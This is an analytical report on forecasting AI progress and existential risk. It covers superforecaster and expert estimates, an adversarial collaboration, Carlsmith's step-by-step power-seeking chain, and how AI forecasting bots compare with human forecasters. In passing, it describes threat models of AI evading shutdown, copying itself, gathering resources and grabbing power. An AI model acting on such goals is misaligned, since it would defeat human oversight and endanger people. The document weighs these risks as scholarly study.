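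Other published estimates vary even more. Hadshar lists 0.0005% by 2120 from one writer, 1.9% by 2100 from the Metaculus community, and 10% by 2120 from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition also covers disasters that people survive but never recover from.

The superforecasters gave low figures but did not dismiss the risk. They thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Both groups also said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for preventing such disasters.

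It is also unclear how literally to take numbers this small. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that, in its survey of the public, people who answered in odds put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the answer format probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the institute hadn't tested it.

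Even waiting until 2100 might not settle whose estimate to trust. If no catastrophe has happened by then, that outcome will have been only 1.1 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% as under the experts' 12%.

### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

The XPT based its bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts on reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) for questions that take decades to resolve. The organiser puts skilled forecasters in separate teams and asks each team to predict the other's median forecast. Scores are available within days. If the teams can't collude, and each expects the other to think hard, the best strategy is to work out the most reasonable answer and assume that the other team will find it too.

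In the XPT, people who were good at this gave lower estimates of risk. The table compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group.

| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 16 superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top 5 AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |

This is weak evidence for trusting the low numbers. Only five experts are in the top group. Superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their advantage may simply come from knowing how their friends think. Reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they do over 80 years.

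### Are accurate forecasters more worried about AI, or less?

A more direct approach is to compare people's forecasting accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute did this by measuring XPT participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

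This rules out a strong link, though not a weak one. Suppose half the variation in people's scores on 38 questions is luck. A true correlation of 0.2 between skill and worry would then appear as about 0.14. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15.

The questions may also have been poorly suited to showing whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. According to a passage from the full XPT report, quoted under the announcement, the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 short-run indicators. If two people make the same forecast, the outcome can't show which of them to trust on other questions.

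Forecasters with excellent records also disagree. Another commenter noted that Samotsvety and Metaculus, two of the strongest performers in an annual contest run by Scott Alexander, both give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admits that this is a tiny sample, chosen by someone who shares the higher estimates. Still, trusting whoever has the best record leads to different answers depending on which record one picks.

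### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

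The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and given good reasons. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who seemed likely to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Because the institute picked people who disagreed, the gap between the two groups does not measure how divided experts are in general.

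The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics read essays making the case for AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other group did.

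The two groups still disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

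The definition explains some of the gap. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and many sceptics thought killing most people would be far easier than killing everyone. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%, a ratio of 32, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe.

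### What each side argued

The sceptics started from two facts: the world usually changes slowly, and extinction is extremely rare. For AI to end humanity by 2100, they said, many things would have to go wrong within a few decades. Someone would have to build a powerful enough system, the system would have to acquire a goal that involved killing people, and all the safeguards would have to fail. The system would also have to reach millions of people in remote places, which would take great effort for little benefit. The sceptics expected robotics to lag behind software and thought people would notice dangerous behaviour in time to respond. Above all, they distrusted long theoretical arguments with no real examples behind them.

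The concerned participants thought there was no good set of past cases to start from. If they had to choose one, they would pick the arrival of a more intelligent species, since large mammals died out on most continents after humans reached them. They also argued that almost any goal gives a capable AI reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off (instrumental convergence). They added that competent people had worked for years on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and had made little progress, and that competition gives companies reasons to hurry.

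Each side's starting point has a weakness. The superforecasters' XPT estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI is about 90 times the 0.0043% they gave to natural causes, so they can't have taken it straight from the historical rate of extinction. Most of it comes from a judgment about how much risk AI adds, and there is no historical rate for that. The concerned group's comparison does involve a rate, but one member lowered their estimate during the project after learning more about how often other species died out once humans arrived.

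### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", events that would change somebody's estimate, and collected forecasts on the most promising ones. Nearly all would resolve by 2030. For each, participants estimated the probability that it would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The table shows group medians for some of these cruxes.

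| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
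| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| The US requires testing of AI before release | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.1% |

The groups disagreed most about whether the United States would require testing, but the answer wouldn't change the median estimate in either group. Apart from a question about economic growth by 2070, the most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The answer to the question about alignment researchers would widen the gap on average, because the concerned participants expected to become a little more worried if the researchers didn't change their minds, while most sceptics expected to keep the same estimate either way.

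The METR question did the most to bring the sides together. In the pair with the median result on it, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%. Yael gave METR a 31.5% chance of finding these abilities by the end of 2030. Yael's estimate of the risk would rise to 30.5% if METR found them and fall to 19.4% if it didn't, while Blake's would barely move. The gap would therefore grow in the first case and shrink in the second. When the two outcomes are weighted by a compromise between Blake's and Yael's probabilities of the finding, the gap shrinks on average by about one percentage point, or 5%.

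There is a mathematical limit on how much such questions can be expected to change a forecaster's estimate. A consistent forecaster can't expect their estimate to rise or fall on average, so someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute also notes that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. But the project asked about events one at a time. Several surprises in a row could have a much larger effect, and nobody gave a forecast for that.

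The groups disagreed less over longer time spans. Both thought that AI better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks would probably exist by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, that at least one of a list of bad outcomes would happen in the next thousand years. The list included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

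Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. That is true for the broad list of outcomes, which includes some much milder than extinction. But the two groups' median probabilities that AI will deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%, even though both groups expected very capable AI by then.

### Do misses on AI progress count against a low estimate?

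Superforecasters did worse than the AI experts at predicting AI progress, so many people infer that the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk are too low as well.

The experts underestimated progress too. The median expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, but it happened in 2025. If such misses are a reason to raise estimates of risk, both groups have reason to raise theirs.

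In a survey after the XPT, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, this assumption raised the median superforecaster's estimate from 0.225% to 1% and the median expert's from 2% to 6%. (The survey worded its extinction question slightly differently from the tournament.) This suggests that a superforecaster who had been wrong only about timing should move to about 1%, and that the ratio between the groups' estimates would shrink only from nine to six.

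The sceptics in the collaboration thought it twice as likely as the concerned participants did that AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, so unless the question's rules were unusually strict, the sceptics were closer. But they had already said that this outcome would tell them almost nothing about extinction and would leave their median estimate of that risk at 0.12%. The concerned participants' median estimate of extinction risk was slightly lower if AI solved such problems (20%) than if it didn't (about 24%).

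Superforecasters' misses on AI progress are a stronger reason to doubt their low estimates of catastrophe if the same habit caused both. Expecting slow change led them to underestimate language models, and it may also lead them to underestimate the risk of disasters that have never happened. But it also made them more accurate than the experts on green technology. The record doesn't contain anything similar enough to either side's scenario to show whether extinction is more like language models' test scores, where expecting slow change failed, or the price of hydrogen, where it worked.

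A reader who starts out trusting both groups equally would average the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, giving a 1.7% chance of extinction by 2100. If the AI results make the experts three times as credible, and all of that credibility carries over to questions about extinction, the average rises to 2.3%. Even if the experts become 65 times as credible, the largest figure from the earlier comparison, it rises only to 3%. Under the most generous assumptions, the record on AI progress less than doubles this reader's estimate. It matters much more to someone who had trusted only the superforecasters.

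### Multiplying the steps

Some forecasters break a catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply. The best-known example is a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on AI that seeks power. The first four steps below are as Hadshar gives them, and the last row is derived from Carlsmith's total.

| By 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
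|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| They have good reasons to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that don't grab power are much harder to make than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use grab power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Remaining steps to an existential catastrophe | about 37% | 5% |

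The multiplication is mechanical, but each input is a judgment. Separating the steps makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement and to see how much progress in AI can change the total. If recent results made the first two steps certain, the total would rise from 5% to just under 10%. Only evidence about the later steps, such as how hard it is to keep such systems from seeking power, could push it much higher.

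A common objection to multiplying the probabilities of many steps is that the result is too low, partly because people avoid probabilities near 100%. If ten steps each have a true chance of 95%, the whole chain has a 60% chance, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% gets 11%.

Another reason is that people forget how much the earlier steps should change their view of the later ones. Imagine a coin flip decides whether alignment is hard or easy. If it's hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it's easy, each has a 30% chance. Before anything happens, every step looks 60% likely, and multiplying gives a 22% chance of all three. The right answer is 38%, because once the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, and the remaining steps become more likely.

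A chain also counts only one route to disaster, and its result depends on whether the forecaster breaks disaster or safety into steps. The sceptics in the collaboration stressed how many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Yael replied that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning survival also needs many things to go right. If each of four steps has an 80% probability, the chance of disaster is 41% when the steps lead to disaster and 59% when they lead to safety.

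None of this shows that Carlsmith's 5% is too low. Carlsmith stated each step as conditional on the earlier ones and used few steps, which reduces the error from excess caution at each one. A detailed chain can also overestimate the risk if the forecaster leaves out a step at which people could have intervened. Forecasters can check an estimate by working out the same risk twice, once as a chain of steps towards disaster and once as a chain towards safety. If the two answers differ a lot, neither deserves much confidence.

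### A risk question that reality overtook

A few forecasts have linked a measurable AI ability to a particular harm, and AI already has one of those abilities. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on AI and epidemics. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. Most participants didn't expect that before 2030. When researchers tested for this ability, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already did as well as the virologists.

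The forecasts of the ability were therefore at least five years too late, a bigger miss than on most benchmarks. AI Digest's respondents made a similar error when they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for weapons risk in 2025. In both cases forecasters were too slow to expect dangerous abilities, which bear more directly on catastrophe than mathematics scores do.

The estimate of 1.5% remains untested. It would take about 130 years without such an epidemic to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by five to one.

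Still, unlike a single estimate of doom by 2100, the study recorded in advance how much the ability would change the experts' view. When the ability arrived, they were therefore committed to raising their estimate of the yearly risk fivefold, before allowing for new safeguards. They also estimated that screening orders for synthetic DNA and protecting AI models against misuse would together bring that risk back down to 0.4%.

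## Do mixed methods and AI forecasters do better than the three methods alone?

Few forecasters use only one method. Lifland ran a model and then adjusted its date by hand, the Good Judgment Project weighted people's forecasts by formula, and epidemiologists averaged volunteers' predictions with those of their models. More recently, developers have built programs in which a language model reads the news and estimates a probability, and a fixed rule combines the estimates from many runs. The best of these programs now forecast about as well as the best people, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

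### Adjusting, weighting and averaging

One common mixture starts from a fitted trend and adjusts it for whatever the trend leaves out. On AI, the adjustments that can be checked have tended to go in the wrong direction. Cotra lowered an estimate of algorithmic progress that was already too slow, and Todd chose a pace below the faster trend, though the faster trend proved closer. These are only two cases, and a proper test needs both the trend's figure and the adjusted figure for many resolved questions. The AI Futures Project publishes both, but its forecast dates haven't arrived yet.

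The second mixture is a formula that weights human forecasts. Its main test on AI questions, the Metaculus analysis described earlier, gave mixed results.

The third is a plain average of human and model forecasts, as has been used for COVID-19 cases. It may improve accuracy less for AI, because people look at the same graphs that the models are fitted to. In April 2026, for example, the experts' median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon was within 20 minutes of the slower trend line, so averaging the two would have barely changed the forecast.

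ForecastBench allows a much larger test of adjustment, on all subjects and with a market price as the starting point instead of a trend. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. For these, forecasters see the price from ten days before their answers are due and can copy or change it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market and that none was significantly more accurate after a correction for multiple testing. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, because it uses the price on the due date, which reflects ten days of news they hadn't seen. But on the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

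ForecastBench also runs its own simple models with and without the market price. On its index, always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price would have scored 70.9. Their changes to the price therefore lowered their score, and bail judges who overruled an algorithm showed a similar pattern. The superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi AI came closest to beating the market.

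### How a language model makes a forecast

The in-house bots that Metaculus enters in its own contests are a simple example. A news service collects recent articles on the question. A language model then follows a prompt of about 30 lines, which includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world changes slowly most of the time. The model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to, and then gives a probability. The program repeats this five times and submits a combination of the answers.

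Stronger systems do more research and use more models. Cassi's system breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for each, discards old or irrelevant pages, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to review their reasoning and produce a final forecast. When Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, it gave 7%, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. Preseen, a rival company, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

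Repeating the forecast helps because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different probabilities. Averaging removes that noise but not the errors one model makes every time, so some builders mix models from different companies. One open-source bot includes xAI's Grok because its forecasts are less correlated with the others'. Adding more bots doesn't always help. In the summer 2026 contest, Wilson found that a team of the ten best bots scored almost level with the professionals, while a team of all 274 was 12 points behind.

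Many systems end with recalibration, in which the developer compares past forecasts with outcomes and fits a correction, usually by raising the odds to a power and multiplying them by a constant (Platt scaling). Extremising is the special case with a power above 1 and a constant of 1. If a system's 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time, a power of 0.63 corrects them and lowers a 99% forecast to 95%. Applying such a correction to bots' forecasts from two earlier Metaculus contests improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

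How the developer prompts a model also affects its accuracy. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models the same news with two different prompts. One asked directly for a probability. The other asked for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome. OpenAI's o3 was less accurate with the script, with a Brier score of 0.199 compared with 0.135 for the direct prompt.

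### A fixed procedure with judgment inside

These systems have features of both sides of Meehl's distinction. The procedure is mechanical in that every question gets the same kind of search, the same prompt and the same averaging rule, and nobody overrides the result. But no one wrote down a rule for turning thirty news articles into a forecast of 20%, and two runs on the same question can give different answers, so that step resembles human judgment.

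The nearest precedent for AI forecasters may be Dawes's formulas, which copied human judges and beat them by being consistent. A language model has also learned from human reasoning, in vast amounts, and doesn't get tired. The comparison is loose, because nobody can read a language model's weights the way anyone could read the few weights in Dawes's formulas.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, suggests that forecasting may need less judgment than people thought. A forecaster who works with Preseen, de Neufville had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete. In this account, people often rely on intuition because the full analysis would take them a week, while an AI system can do it in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's documents. If that is the main advantage, the systems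 should do best where there is a lot to look up.

An AI system's track record is also harder to interpret than a person's, because developers replace the underlying model every few months. Last year's record may be of little use for judging this year's version.

### The parity result

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's came closest, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. If a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time for Cassi's system and 14–16% of the time for the others. These results don't prove equality, because a slightly worse system would often produce them too, and the superforecasters still ranked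 first overall.

The systems did best on the half of the test that a computer generates from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. They had matched superforecasters on these questions by May, and by July 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary table that uses only this half. On market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median. By Dominus's figures, Cassi's system beat the market's Brier score by 0.022, and the superforecasters beat the market's score by 0.017. The difference between these margins is far smaller than the uncertainty in either.

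The comparison has little human data. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered once, in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have resolved, and these count for as much in the overall score as 521 resolved questions from data series. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it has to extrapolate statistically from 2024 to compare people with newer systems, and that this becomes less reliable over time. It describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

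Two of the three methods had been used to forecast the date of parity. In October 2025 the institute extended a straight line through the models' scores and got November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. On the LEAP panel, even the most bullish group, the superforecasters, gave a median date of 2028 for AI passing them on this test. Parity came four months before the date from the trend line. Passing superforecasters is harder than matching them, so the panel's forecasts could still turn out right, but the trend has been more accurate so far.

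### What Good Judgment objects to

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published about a week after the announcement, mainly objects that the human score comes from people who worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teams beat individuals, so the 2024 score probably understates what superforecasters can do.

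Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Two of the institute's examples of market questions were whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer both, whereas clients usually ask about situations with little data. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel had raised a similar concern before the result, and Good Judgment quoted one saying that with enough AI entries, one would eventually pass the human score by luck.

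The third objection is that the systems may be copying the market. The forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. This is a serious problem for most entries, as Dominus's comparison shows. It is a weaker one for Cassi's system, because copying an old price can't beat the market and the superforecasters saw the prices too. A system with web access might still find a newer price than the one in its prompt, and outside developers don't publish enough detail to rule that out.

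Good Judgment's best example is a *Financial Times* comparison of an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI system did as well as the market, but according to its written reasons, it had relied heavily on market trackers. A system that starts from the market price will tend to share the market's mistakes. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but moving from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by less than 0.01 and risks an unlimited penalty under the log score.

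### Contests against live professionals

In Metaculus's contests, professionals chosen for their forecasting records answer the same new questions as the bots, so the bots aren't compared with an old human score. The professionals have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots can't see. Metaculus picks the bot team by ranking bots on questions that the professionals didn't answer, so a bot can't qualify through luck on the questions used to compare the two groups.

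The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the bots did.

| Contest | Bot team's score | Extra probability professionals gave the outcome | Clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 12% | yes |
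| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 19% | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 22% | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% | no |

In July 2026, Good Judgment could still cite these contests as evidence that professionals led by a large margin. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) did not report the spring result until September. Individual professionals kept a lead for longer. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

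The bots and the professionals seem to make different errors, which favors averaging their forecasts. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on the others, though these samples are small. Under the log score, the average of two probabilities never scores worse than the average of their two scores. Averaging the summer teams' forecasts would therefore have scored at most 0.13 points below the professionals alone. On a question where one team gave the outcome 60% and the other 40%, the averaged forecast would have scored about 2 points above the teams' average score.

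Many people already forecast with AI help. De Neufville reports that top forecasters use AI to find information, so recent "human" scores partly reflect AI help. In an experiment with 991 people, access to an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24–28%. This result doesn't show whether a person can still improve the forecasts of a system as good as the best people.

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest between people and bots, with about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people came first and second and Preseen's bot came third. On 20 August, with the summer contest still running, a bot led with 661 points, the best person had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. Metaculus forecasters had given a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer season. Rankings over fifty questions involve a lot of luck, and partway through the summer only two of the ten best people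 from spring were in the top ten again.

AI forecasters may also be unable to improve much beyond parity with trained people. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error comes from chance (the q(1 − q) term in the Brier formula). The bots' small gain between spring and summer 2026 is consistent with this, but it could easily have been luck, and it doesn't show whether progress has reached a limit or only slowed temporarily.

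### Do AI systems forecast AI any better?

No published score shows that mixed methods or AI forecasters do better than the three methods alone on AI questions. Metaculus included AI questions in its spring contest, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March, but it reported results by question type, not by subject. A separate score for the AI questions would be too uncertain to show much. The spring result, based on 99 questions, had an uncertainty of about 3.6 points either way. With ten AI questions, the uncertainty would be roughly 11 points, which could hide a gap as big as the one in 2024.

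The anecdotal evidence is discouraging. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a forecasting anomaly, where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, so averaging their forecasts would also have given 5%. AI solved one that autumn. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think AI forecasting has a problem. A single 5% event is weak evidence, but it fits a long series of errors in the same direction.

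The bots' instructions may contribute, since Metaculus's prompt tells them to favour the status quo. That is good advice on elections and wars, but superforecasters followed it in the XPT and underestimated the progress of language models. A developer could change the prompt for AI questions, but would have to judge how much, which raises the same problem as adjusting a trend by hand.

The closest thing to a direct test concerns existing AI systems. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, had Claude estimate how accurately systems would perform on a benchmark, using each system's name, some public facts and a few sample questions. On seven benchmarks, the estimates explained 50–89% of the real differences between systems. But all seven were older than the end of Claude's training data, so it could have read about the results. On eight newer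 benchmarks, where Claude couldn't have seen the results and had no sample questions, its estimates ranked the systems little better than their release dates did.

Some language models have also forecast future scores on AI benchmarks. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) collected their predictions for dates after April 2026 on tests including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. DeepSeek's R1 consistently predicted smaller gains and earlier plateaus than the other models did. Once those dates have passed, scoring the predictions against a logit line fitted to the same past data would be a fair comparison of a language model's judgment with a formula.

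### Conditional, long-run and rare questions

Policymakers often ask conditional questions, about what would happen if they took a particular action. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

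Even a good conditional forecast may not show cause and effect. If a party tends to win elections during recessions, the economy will often be bad after it wins, whether or not its policies did any harm. A forecaster can reduce this problem by conditioning on the state of the economy before the vote and other factors. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a panel of people but manageable for a program. To test whether such forecasts work, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

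Long-run questions have no comparable shortcut. Almost all the questions in the bots' record resolved within months, and those in Lu's test resolved after 38 days on average. The systems gave similar answers about colds in 2040, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because they may share models and sources. Alexander also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's a 2.2% chance. Alexander, whose allies are investing heavily in that outcome, did not accept these figures, partly because AI experts had outperformed superforecasters on AI before.

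Testing forecasts of rare events takes very large samples. Say a system gives a 1% chance to events that actually happen one time in 1,000. Ruling out the 1% figure at the usual statistical standard takes about 300 questions without a single event. People can't answer that many, but an AI system can. Researchers could therefore check its small probabilities on events such as bankruptcies or natural disasters, but they can't build a sample like that for AI catastrophes.
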